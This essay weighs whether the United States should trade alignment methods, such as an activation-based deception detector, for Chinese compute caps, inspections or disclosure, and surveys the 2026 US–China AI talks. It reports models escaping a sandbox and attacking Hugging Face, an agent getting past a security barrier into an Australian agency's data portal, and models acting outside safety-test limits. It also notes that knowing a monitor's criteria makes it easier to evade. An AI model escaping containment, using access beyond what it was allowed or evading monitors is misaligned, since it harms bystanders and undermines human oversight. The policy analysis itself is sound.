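# Trading AI Alignment Knowledge for a Rival's Restraint or Openness

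## What would be traded, and between whom

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system act as its developers intend, and of noticing when it does not. A country or company that is better at this than a rival can give the rival its methods, keep them, or trade them for something such as slower development or a look inside the rival's laboratories. The United States and China are the most important pair at present, although two competing companies could make the same kind of trade.

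In a hypothetical trade, the US government offers China an American laboratory's method for detecting deception in language models. The method identifies answers that a model's own internal computations mark as false. In return, China caps the computing power that its developers may use in their largest training runs and admits inspectors to the data centres where those runs take place. China gets models it can trust more, and the United States gets a slower rival and some idea of what that rival is doing.

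In this example the United States is the *leader*, the side ahead in AI knowledge, and China is the *laggard*. The cap is a form of *restraint*, meaning an agreed limit on AI development. The detection method is an *alignment advance*, meaning a method or finding that makes an AI system more likely to act as its developers intend, or makes it easier to detect when it doesn't.

### What an alignment advance is

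The deception detector is an interpretability tool, a way of reading what goes on inside a model. To build a simple version, researchers ask the model several thousand questions and tell it to answer half honestly and half falsely. For each answer, they record the model's activations, a long list of numbers *h* that the network computes while producing its reply. They then find a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* such that *w·h + b* is high for the false answers and low for the honest ones. The developer can then compute *w·h + b* for every new answer and examine the answer more closely if the result exceeds a threshold.

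The detector's weights fit only one model, because another network arranges its numbers differently, so China could not simply plug in the American detector. The United States would instead hand over the method for building one: the questions, the code, advice on where in the network to look, and a record of the cases in which the detector fails. A detector built on lies that researchers told a model to tell may well miss other kinds of lies. Some engineers would probably have to go along to explain the method.

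Training methods change the model itself. In the best known, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer adjusts the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. This made chatbots better behaved and also much more useful. *Capability spillover* is the degree to which a safety technique also makes AI systems more powerful or useful. Because of it, a leader that gives a rival a training method may also help that rival build a better product.

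Dangerous-capability tests measure how much harm a model could do, for instance by setting it problems in virology or asking it to break into a computer inside a sandbox, a sealed test environment. Sharing these tests would show a rival what to look for, but it would also reveal what the leader fears, and a developer with bad intentions could train a model to do well on them. In monitoring, a second model or a person checks what a model does while it works, along with any reasoning it writes down, and stops it or raises an alarm if something looks wrong. Secrecy makes monitoring somewhat more effective, since anyone who knows exactly what a monitor looks for can more easily get around it.

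Developers publish much of their alignment research, so they can trade only the methods, data and engineering experience they keep to themselves. AI models now help to produce these. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. One experiment on one problem proves little. If the result is typical, though, a developer with a lead in AI can quickly gain a lead in alignment knowledge, which gives it more to trade, but a lagging rival with decent models can also rediscover a method instead of trading for it.

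### Why a rival's failure would matter to the leader

The incidents of summer 2026 suggest that an unsafe model can hurt others besides its developer, and that the leader therefore cannot treat alignment knowledge like any other trade secret. According to IFP, several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal sandbox in July, took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) put the number of agents, or models that carry out tasks by themselves, at 700.

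Dylan Welch lists several later incidents in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations that same month, and evaluators caught Google's Gemini and Kimi-K3, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, acting outside the limits of safety tests. According to 陈 (2026), in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, a report for Chinese state television, an OpenAI agent was gathering Australian health data in June when a security barrier blocked it. The agent found a way into the data portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency, took internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI noticed in August and told the Australians on 10 September.

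None of these accounts describes damage on a national scale. But Hugging Face and the Australian institute had no part in building the models that broke into their systems, and a more capable Chinese model with the same faults could break into the systems of American hospitals or banks. That gives the leader a selfish reason to want the laggard's models to be safe.

The list is also a little awkward for the leader, because three of the four companies Welch names are American. That may only be because American companies have more capable models, or because they investigate and publish more. Still, a country can lead in building AI without having alignment methods that work, and a Chinese negotiator could fairly question the value of a method if its owner's models had just hacked three organisations.

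### What the leader could ask for in return

A compute limit caps the amount of computation used in AI development. The compute for a single training run, *C*, is usually estimated as *C ≈ 6ND*, where *N* is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. A cap of 10²⁶ operations would allow, for example, a model of 200 billion parameters trained on about 83 trillion tokens. Negotiators could also cap a company's yearly total or a country's stock of advanced chips. Compute is a natural thing to limit because large runs need thousands of chips in a few big buildings, which outsiders could count, though how accurately is disputed.

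The United States already obtains some of this without giving anything in return. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That same week the Commerce Department tightened the rules again and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Unlike these controls, an agreed cap would cover chips that China makes itself. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they built up their own supply, although he thought they were "probably many years behind". If they catch up sooner, an agreed cap will be worth more relative to an export ban.

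Inspections give outsiders access to data centres, records or the models themselves. They can be used to check a compute limit, and could also show whether the laggard is using the alignment method it received. They are intrusive, because an inspector who can confirm the size of a training run may also learn a company's trade secrets or a government's military secrets.

Under *reciprocal disclosure*, each side reveals its safety research, tests or incidents because the other side does. It slows neither side down, and either can stop as soon as the other does, so it is probably the easiest of these to get. The Australian case gives some idea of its value, since an alert in June would have been much more useful than an email in September.

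### Share, sell or withhold

The leader can share an alignment advance without conditions, share it only if the rival does something specified in return, or withhold it whatever the rival offers.

Suppose an alignment advance would lower the chance of a Chinese AI disaster by *d*, and such a disaster would do the United States harm *H*. Sharing the advance would also help China compete, at a loss to the United States of *c* in relative power or profit. Sharing it for free is worthwhile if *dH > c*. If the United States gets a concession worth *r* in return, the condition becomes *dH + r > c*. For example, if *H* is 100, *c* is 3 and the advance cuts the risk by two percentage points, free sharing brings a benefit of 2 and a loss of 3. The United States should then keep the advance to itself unless it can get a concession worth more than 1.

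If the advance instead cuts the risk by five points, sharing gains the leader 5 and loses it 3, so the leader comes out ahead even with nothing in return. It would still like the concession, but if China refuses, withholding the advance hurts the leader. China may guess this and wait for the leader to share anyway. The leader then lacks a *credible threat*, one that the other side believes because carrying it out would be in the threatener's interest when the time came.

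Much of the disagreement is about the size of these quantities. People who think that alignment advances prevent disasters and carry little capability spillover will lean towards giving them away, while those who think that the spillover is large, or that Chinese power is itself the main danger, will lean towards withholding them. *Risk compensation*, which means taking more risks because a protective measure has made each one smaller, could even make *d* negative. For example, a laggard with a good deception detector might deploy models that it would otherwise have held back.

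The formula also treats the concession as if it arrived all at once, but the laggard has to keep its cap month after month, while the leader can never take back the knowledge it hands over. With no world government to punish cheating, the bargain would have to be a *self-enforcing agreement*, which each side keeps because breaking it would leave that side worse off. *H* also counts only American losses, although people in countries outside the negotiations would face the risk too while the two sides bargained. This raises the ethical question of whether the leader may withhold protection as a bargaining tool at all.

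### Where US–China talks stand

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Pacing* means slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. The signatories were particularly worried about AI that does the research for its own successors. IFP assessed the letter and found empirical support for the claim that companies are close to automating that research, but thought the claims about risk and remedy were harder to measure. It called the word "pacing" vague and proposed its own version, in which regulators would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power into safety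 work or into spreading existing products. IFP also advised the US government to use its talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined the call in September. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), his essay urged the United States to slow China's progress and keep its chip restrictions, but also argued that global pacing "will require cooperation with China". China's foreign ministry responded by complaining about "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down.

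Chinese and American officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. 陈 reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, while Lim and Kok write that the two leaders discussed the idea without formalising it. Both accounts would fit an agreement in principle with the details still open.

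On 20 September, Bessent announced that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, quotes him as wanting more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for incidents, which Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed from the Chinese side. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that neither government explained which incidents would count or what a notice would contain. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for artificial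 intelligence. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, told Chinese state television that he understood the channel was already running. That seems optimistic, since AFP's *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* still described it in November as an idea that the leaders would try to advance.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for human control of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Trump said he and Xi both favoured some minimal guardrails. When a reporter asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that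 they had not gone into definitions (B.T., *Trump*, 2026).

No government appears to have offered alignment knowledge in exchange for a rival's restraint or openness. The closest example is Bessent's remark on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Testing methods are alignment advances, but this would be a trade of knowledge for knowledge. Nobody has publicly tied it to a compute limit or to inspections.

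Washington would also have to persuade, pay or compel American companies to share their methods before it had much to offer. Companies own most of the methods worth having, and Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their products in China. Lim and Kok observe that the private sector has so far had no part in the proposed alert system. Unofficial contacts are more active. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of meetings between American and Chinese experts at think tanks and universities, and a proposal to trade safety methods for restraint might well be raised there first. Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

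## The case for sharing only in exchange

The main argument for *conditional sharing*, in which the laggard has to give something in return, is that a safer method does not stop a race. Suppose the United States gives China the deception detector and asks for nothing in return. Chinese laboratories would catch more of their models' lies, but they would still be trying to overtake American laboratories and have reason to train the next model before they understood the last. The United States would have given away something China wanted without slowing the race.

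In the earlier example, sharing the detector freely cut the risk of disaster by five points, which left the United States ahead by 2 after a competitive loss of 3. Suppose the risk falls from 10% to 5%, and a compute cap then halves it to 2.5% by giving Chinese developers more time to test each model. The detector and the cap together are worth 7.5, which leaves the United States ahead by 4.5 after the same loss.

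China might refuse. If the United States then withholds the detector, it gets nothing, so it is choosing between a guaranteed payoff of 2 and a probability *p* of getting 4.5. Bargaining is better if *4.5p > 2*, which means China has to be more than about 44% likely to accept. The figures are invented and don't account for delay, during which Chinese models run without the detector.

The case is stronger if a slower pace makes the detector more useful. Once the detector flags an answer, somebody has to find out why the model lied and perhaps retrain it, and a company that expects a competitor's release next week may not bother. If Chinese laboratories in a hurry got only two of the five points of risk reduction, free sharing would leave the United States one point worse off, while sharing combined with a cap could still deliver all five.

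### Why the laggard might need paying

China has shown little interest in slowing down without getting something in return. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, rejected American calls for a slowdown, saying "Development is paramount", according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Chinese experts had already told the state-run Global Times that both sides of the American debate about slowing down wanted to contain China, according to a September report, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026).

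Gao also said that regulation should concentrate on making AI systems trustworthy. An alignment advance does roughly that, so he may have turned down the American request while describing something the United States could offer in return. Other senior Chinese figures have expressed similar worries. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned in 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" would produce a "gray rhino", meaning a serious, obvious threat that everyone ignores. However, speeches don't commit China to anything, and none of these people has said what China would give up for better safety methods.

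Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is already the rational choice for each country. If they are right, the United States would not need to trade its alignment advances for restraint, and could keep them for some other purpose or give them away. Gao's refusal doesn't settle whether they are right, because he was responding to American company heads, and Washington had made no binding offer to slow down as well. But two governments that both prefer mutual restraint can still fail to agree on it if one expects to lose more from the terms. Sharing alignment knowledge with that government could make up the difference.

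How much China would ask for in return also depends on what it is giving up. *Superintelligence* usually means AI far more capable than any human. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to build superintelligence first. China might therefore ask for little in return for a promise not to build it, and the United States would get correspondingly little for its detector. A cap on ordinary frontier training would reduce the risk more, but it is also the kind of limit that Gao says China should refuse.

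### What the existing proposals offer and ask

The proposals closest to conditional sharing mostly offer money, access to models or security guarantees. They are generally called *strategic benefit-sharing*, in which a leading country gives others some of the gains from advanced AI in exchange for agreements it wants. The essay *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could give competitor states "defense-dominant narrow AI models", which do one kind of task and help defenders more than attackers, as a model for developing protection against bioweapons might. In return, the competitors would credibly commit to stop certain high-risk AI development and not to undermine the American lead, for example by stealing the weights of frontier models. With its lead secure, the United States could slow down and do more safety work.

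The essay also describes ways for the United States to keep some control over what it gives. It could offer models one to three generations old, limit how fast they run, or provide access over the internet that it can cut off at any time. It could not cut off access to an alignment method after sharing it. The essay's closest equivalent to trading alignment knowledge is a "seat at the table", where the United States could invite foreign scientists to join its technical safety work or let other governments add their own tests to those that American models must pass. This would pass on alignment knowledge gradually, through people, and the United States could stop if the other side broke its word.

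Larger concessions might require *power-sharing*, which the essay distinguishes from benefit-sharing because it significantly changes the balance of power between giver and recipient. China might well refuse to give up its most advanced AI programme for benefits alone, since the United States could later break the agreement while keeping control of an overwhelmingly powerful technology. The United States might have to offer something like a say in how it uses its best models. Sharing a deception detector would be benefit-sharing, while sharing a training method that also makes models much more capable would be closer to power-sharing and might therefore win larger concessions.

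*Chips for Peace*, a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that the essay builds on, is aimed at a wider group of countries. Members of a coalition, probably led by the United States, would regulate AI safety at home and prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities. Shared benefits would "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation". The reward for restraint is again a share of AI's gains, and alignment methods have no particular role.

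*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the leader accepts limits on its development. An American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, and China, with far fewer chips, threatens war if American development continues. The United States agrees to slow down and let China check that it has. China may also receive the previous generation of American models or a direct share of American economic growth. China can get both restraint and compensation because the United States takes its threat seriously.

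Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, recommend a transactional agreement between Trump and Xi. The United States would reassure Beijing that it does not intend to use AI to undermine Communist Party rule, and the two countries would agree on guardrails that each could verify, probably by tracking computing power. They mention sharing safety lessons "where appropriate" as a way to make American products more attractive abroad, without requiring recipients to give anything in return.

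Alignment knowledge would also be shared under Plan A, the scenario that *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines. The United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. During the pause each declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and research is open to view. Safety research continues on both sides, so each would presumably learn from the other's without giving anything in return. But computing power keeps growing while the models stay the same. The time that the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months two years later, and secret cheating becomes correspondingly quicker. This weakening of the pause is an argument for the leader to share its alignment advances one at a time, releasing each only while the limits still hold.

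Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager's formal model is closer to the trade considered here. In it, a leader shares technical knowledge with a laggard that agrees not to race. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is also closer, because it offers civilian nuclear technology to countries that forgo nuclear weapons.

### Agreements before a rival deploys

The *rival AI deployment problem* is the question of what to do on learning that a rival will very probably be able to deploy advanced AI within about two years. A government can accept the deployment, negotiate an agreement before it happens, or threaten to set the rival back through sanctions, sabotage or military strikes. Acceptance leaves all the safety decisions to the rival. Coercion may only delay a determined country, and could start a war. An agreement seems the least bad choice if the two sides can find a way to verify compliance, which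 is far from certain.

Under one version of such an agreement, neither side may deploy an advanced system until it can prove that the system is aligned, and the two sides settle in advance what goals such a system may pursue. Governments would probably argue for a long time about the goals. The alignment requirement should be easier to agree on, since hardly anyone wants a system that its own developers can't control.

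Alignment knowledge suits that clause better than chips or money would. A laggard that doesn't know how to prove its system aligned would be promising to wait indefinitely, perhaps while the leader went ahead. If the leader supplies a method of proof, the laggard has a way to meet the condition and gives up much less by making the same promise. No such method exists yet for advanced systems, so for now the leader could offer only ways to get partial evidence, such as better tests.

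OpenAI's charter contains a version of this for companies. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The trailing company would provide both the restraint and the help, on the sole condition that the leader be careful.

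### The threat of throttled trade

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should seek a mutual deal and threaten to throttle trade, most obviously in chips, if China refuses, and that it should be prepared to carry out the threat.

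In his September essay, by contrast, Amodei asked Washington to back up its chip restrictions with a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of foreign data centres, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). If the United States will deny China chips regardless, China gains nothing by agreeing to a limit. Restricting chips can win a concession only if Washington would forgo new restrictions, or relax existing ones, once China complied.

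Analysts disagree about how much pressure the United States can apply. In 2025 China answered American export controls with new licensing rules for rare earths and magnets, and the two sides then agreed in Busan to suspend their measures for a year. An analysis in War on the Rocks concluded that American control over semiconductors gives deeper and longer-lasting leverage than China's control over rare earths. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* puts more weight on China's falling dependence on the American market and its willingness to withhold minerals. Both may be right, since China can be badly short of advanced chips and still able to make restricting its supply expensive for American manufacturers.

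Chips may also be losing their value as a reward. The Trump administration lifted its outright ban on H200 sales to China in January 2026, but a column in The Washington Times noted in May that no sales had gone through and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick regarded Chinese policy as an impediment. Chinese companies were still ordering few of them in November. A threat to cut off chips gives Washington little leverage when Beijing is discouraging its companies from buying them, although a threat to cut off chipmaking equipment or rented computing power might give it more. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a choice for Washington between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of controls, with a middle path more likely than either. That could be the worst position to bargain from, because the controls would be too leaky to worry China but still too useful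 at home for Washington to trade away.

### What safety knowledge could add

An offer and a threat can work together. Let *k* be China's loss from accepting a limit, *v* the value to China of the alignment knowledge on offer, and *t* the harm from throttling that it would avoid by agreeing. China should accept if *v + t > k*. If *k* is 10 and *t* is 7, the threat alone is not enough, but adding knowledge worth 4 brings the total to 11, so China should accept. Sharing the knowledge also benefits the United States directly, because it makes Chinese models safer. Throttling, even if successful, would leave the models China already runs as dangerous as before. Offering chips instead of knowledge would give China more of the compute that the limit is supposed to restrict.

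China might value knowledge more than a promise of trade because the United States can't take knowledge back. A detector that already works in a Chinese laboratory will keep working after a change of American president. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions, and three years later Trump withdrew from the agreement and reimposed the sanctions. A Chinese negotiator who remembers this would put little trust in an American promise not to throttle trade.

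Trading knowledge could be an especially useful way to get information. Pressure works best on things outsiders can count, such as chips or data centres. It works much less well for getting a laboratory to admit that its model lied to testers, because outsiders may never learn that there was anything to admit. Someone who receives a testing method has a reason to discuss the results with its developers, if only to find out whether an odd result comes from the model or the test. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, Xiao Qian (2026), who works on security policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sees room for China and the United States to converge on evaluation methods, testing before deployment and incident reporting, and suggests a joint technical working group that meets regularly. Xiao also advises against new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks. Throttling could therefore get in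 the way of the exchanges that safety knowledge makes possible.

China seems less likely to accept a permanent, one-sided cap in exchange for alignment knowledge. A better detector would make its models safer but leave it in second place. If Goldstein and Salib are right about what China will accept, *k* is enormous for any such cap, and no plausible *v* would be as large. Beijing also hasn't shown that alignment methods are what it most wants from American companies. Chinese officials have questioned why Anthropic denies China ordinary access to its Mythos model, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). A realistic trade would probably secure something smaller, such as incident reports, an agreed set of tests before deployment, or a temporary cap that binds both countries.

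### China's own conditions

The laggard can set conditions too. On 30 August, before the autumn talks, Yuyuan Tantian (2026) published a post about Anthropic. The social media account is affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV and often signals official thinking. Bloomberg reported that the account ruled out "substantive" discussions until the United States proved that its own AI companies are subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. It also insisted that all the participants draw the line between real security threats and mere technological competition together, and accused Washington of trying to make American "safety boundaries" the global default.

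This is conditional sharing in reverse, with China asking the leader for restraint and disclosure and offering only to take part in talks. The demand is partly a bargaining position, and within a month the two governments had agreed to a regular dialogue anyway. It is also reasonable, given how many of the summer's incidents involved American models. An American negotiator would find it easier to secure inspections of Chinese data centres if American ones were already open to auditors.

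The same post repeated a Chinese government warning that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could send information about users to remote servers without their consent. According to Xiao, Alibaba banned Claude internally after China's national vulnerability database reported a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. Chinese officials who believe this are unlikely to welcome finished American safety software into their most advanced laboratories. They might accept a method that Chinese engineers can read line by line and rebuild themselves, but they would need to see much of it before agreeing to what China would give in return.

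## The case for sharing without conditions

If China wants to see most of a method before agreeing to restraint or openness in return, the United States could publish the method and ask for nothing. Chinese engineers could check it for hidden faults, and Chinese models could become safer without negotiation. Publication would also reach developers outside any US–China deal. To trade a method to China, the United States has to keep it from laboratories in Paris and Seoul as well, since one of them might pass it on, even though their models can also go wrong.

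### Alignment knowledge as a public good

A *public good* is something that people can use without leaving less of it for others, and that nobody can easily stop them from using. A published alignment method is a public good, but an unpublished one isn't, because its owner can withhold it and therefore trade it. The safety that a method produces is harder to limit to those who trade for it. If a Chinese laboratory stops a model from breaking out, everyone the model would have attacked benefits, including people in countries that did no alignment research.

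In Venice in 2024, Chinese and Western scientists jointly called it "necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good", according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) considers whether the label fits, drawing on climate change, nuclear safety and global health. Climate change is a discouraging precedent. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost and gets only part of the benefit, so most countries cut too little. A company that has to publish its alignment research might likewise do less of it.

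A company that shared its safety research without conditions would still have commercial reasons to do some. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes worries about reliability and security as a leading obstacle to the use of AI agents. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. It concludes that sharing much of what safety researchers learn serves every party "at little to no competitive cost", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. But that exception covers a lot, because the methods a company has left to trade are mostly the ones it regards as its intellectual property.

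### A joint pledge to publish

The Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, released *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shortly before the September talks. The paper proposes that both countries publish their latest research on alignment and on controlling AI models, and jointly declare such research a public good. This pledge is one of five suggestions, along with an emergency line for AI incidents and a working group on pacing, and the paper doesn't offer it in exchange for any of the others.

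Its main argument is that better alignment techniques give a country or company no long-term competitive advantage. Keeping a technique secret only makes it more likely that somebody else will build a model nobody can control. This puts *c*, the leader's competitive loss in the earlier formula, close to zero, so sharing benefits the leader whenever it lowers the risk at all. If *c* is only 0.5, the leader gains 1.5 by sharing the two-point advance that was not worth giving away before.

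The paper asserts this without fully proving it. A shared danger is a good reason to share a technique, but the technique may still be worth money to whoever has it first, and short-term advantages matter too. Bengio and colleagues report estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are three to twelve months behind the frontier. If the American lead over China is about that long, a method that puts its owner six months ahead could account for a large part of it. Sharing the method would give up that advantage, and capability spillover would add to the loss.

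China might also read the American research and publish nothing itself. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States might want to publish some safety practices anyway, because Chinese developers who used them would be less likely to lose control of their models. It adds that Chinese companies could build the research into open-weight models, which people all over the world use. Washington has exempted Chinese open-weight models from its voluntary framework for American developers, so if Moonshot adopted a published American training method, its American users would gain protection that no American rule currently gives them.

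How well sharing alignment methods would protect people depends on the method. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, which easily removes many safeguards. Bengio and colleagues say that carefully filtering dangerous material out of the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove. Other published methods might still help an ordinary user who runs the model unmodified and doesn't want it to delete a database by mistake, but they would do much less to stop a criminal willing to retrain it.

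Free sharing across the rivalry has already been useful at least once. Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that an open-source model made by the Chinese company Z.ai eventually helped contain the OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face's systems in July. Z.ai had made the model available to everyone, so nobody had to ask Beijing for it during the emergency. However, Z.ai gave away a capable model rather than an alignment method, and presumably did so to win users.

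The Center for American Progress also wanted American officials to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and take questions from the Chinese side. It suspects that Beijing believes its own laboratories are under control and worries more about an American one rushing out a model under pressure from investors. If so, American safety research would interest Chinese officials even if no Chinese company used it, because they could learn from it how well American companies control their models.

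Neither government appears to have taken up the pledge. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting in November that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An official who thinks this way will want to know whether a method would narrow that lead before he agrees to publish it.

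### Safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank, proposes "AI safety in parallel", which is less open than publication. Each country would test and restrain its own models because it believes this serves its own security, whatever the other does. Experts from both countries would also meet to compare threats and safety techniques.

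For example, American officials might explain how they test whether a model can evade human control. China would not have to promise anything in return, and the United States would keep testing its own models even if China tested none. Chinese officials might describe their system of mandatory registration and testing, which Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from without copying its censorship. He also expects some breakthroughs in safety to come from China.

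Full publication gives everyone the method, whereas Sheehan's approach lets the United States choose what to share and with whom. He would share a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, even with an adversary. If a test for a dangerous capability comes too close to instructions for building it, the experts could discuss their general approach instead.

Whether the 25-to-2 trade is a good one depends on how dangerous the models already are. If a Chinese disaster has a 10% chance of happening and would do 100 units of harm to the United States, making the models 25% safer cuts the chance by 2.5 percentage points and the expected harm by 2.5 units. Sharing is then worthwhile unless the 2% gain in Chinese capability does more harm than that to the United States. If the chance of disaster is only 1%, the same technique cuts the expected harm by 0.25 units, and the gain in capability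 could easily do more harm. Sheehan doesn't say how anyone would measure the gain in safety or capability, which would be hard to do for a new technique.

Some knowledge is risky to share even if it doesn't make models more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of research on how AI-driven cyberattacks could damage a country's digital infrastructure. Rivals doing this research together might have to show each other where their own infrastructure is weak. The parallel approach lets the United States leave such work out, and a sensible publication policy would too.

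In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander (2026) adopt Sheehan's framework. They want regular exchanges on how to test for and reduce the dangers from cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable models. Neither country would adopt a safety measure only because the other had agreed to do the same or had made some other concession. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda, and they advise against pressing China to restrict its open-source models.

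Their example is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They argue that the two governments negotiated when and how to announce this policy, but that each had its own reasons for it and would have followed it anyway. Such a statement is easy to make because it requires little sacrifice from either side. It's harder to see either one adopting a cap on training runs alone, since that would be a large sacrifice for both.

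The approach has support among people who have dealt with China. At a Brookings event on 6 October, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with Beijing, said that arms control was the wrong framework for now, partly because negotiators lack the necessary data. At the same event, Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). The Straits Times reported that Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices, which is close to what Sheehan has in mind.

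Parallel sharing isn't entirely unconditional. Sheehan says the United States should walk away if Chinese officials only want looser export controls. American experts who hear nothing useful from their Chinese counterparts will probably say less at the next meeting, so some reciprocity would develop even if no agreement required it.

### Keeping safety out of the bargaining

The Bloomberg Opinion columnist Catherine Thorbecke objects to treating AI safety as something to trade. "Existential risks can't become bargaining chips," she writes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026). She wants to keep safety talks separate from the economic contest, so that a quarrel over tariffs or chips can't delay them. The talks should let each side see what the other fears and what it is doing about it. Otherwise each may assume the other has given up on safety and use this as an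 excuse to speed up.

She mainly argues against a deal in which China promises to be careful in return for chips or lower tariffs. Sheehan is also thinking of this kind of deal when he warns that a country won't do serious safety work as a half-hearted concession to another. Conditional sharing of alignment knowledge is somewhat different, because both halves of the bargain, the detector and the compute cap, are meant to make AI safer. Sheehan's warning still applies to the cap, which Chinese companies might try to evade if they saw it only as a concession. It applies less to the detector, since a laboratory has its own reasons to want a model that doesn't lie to it.

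Thorbecke's argument does matter if the talks fail. If a government will share its detector only in return for a compute cap, it has to withhold the detector when China refuses the cap, which leaves Chinese models more dangerous than they needed to be. MacCarthy and Schonander's rule against conditions of any kind would avoid this.

### Making safety cheap enough to copy

The advice to share safety methods freely predates the present talks. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, urged cautious developers to widely share technical insights about reducing misalignment. He thought they should be more selective about who saw demonstrations of what their most powerful models could do, since these might encourage others to race, and that they should keep secret any code that would let a hacker deploy a dangerous system.

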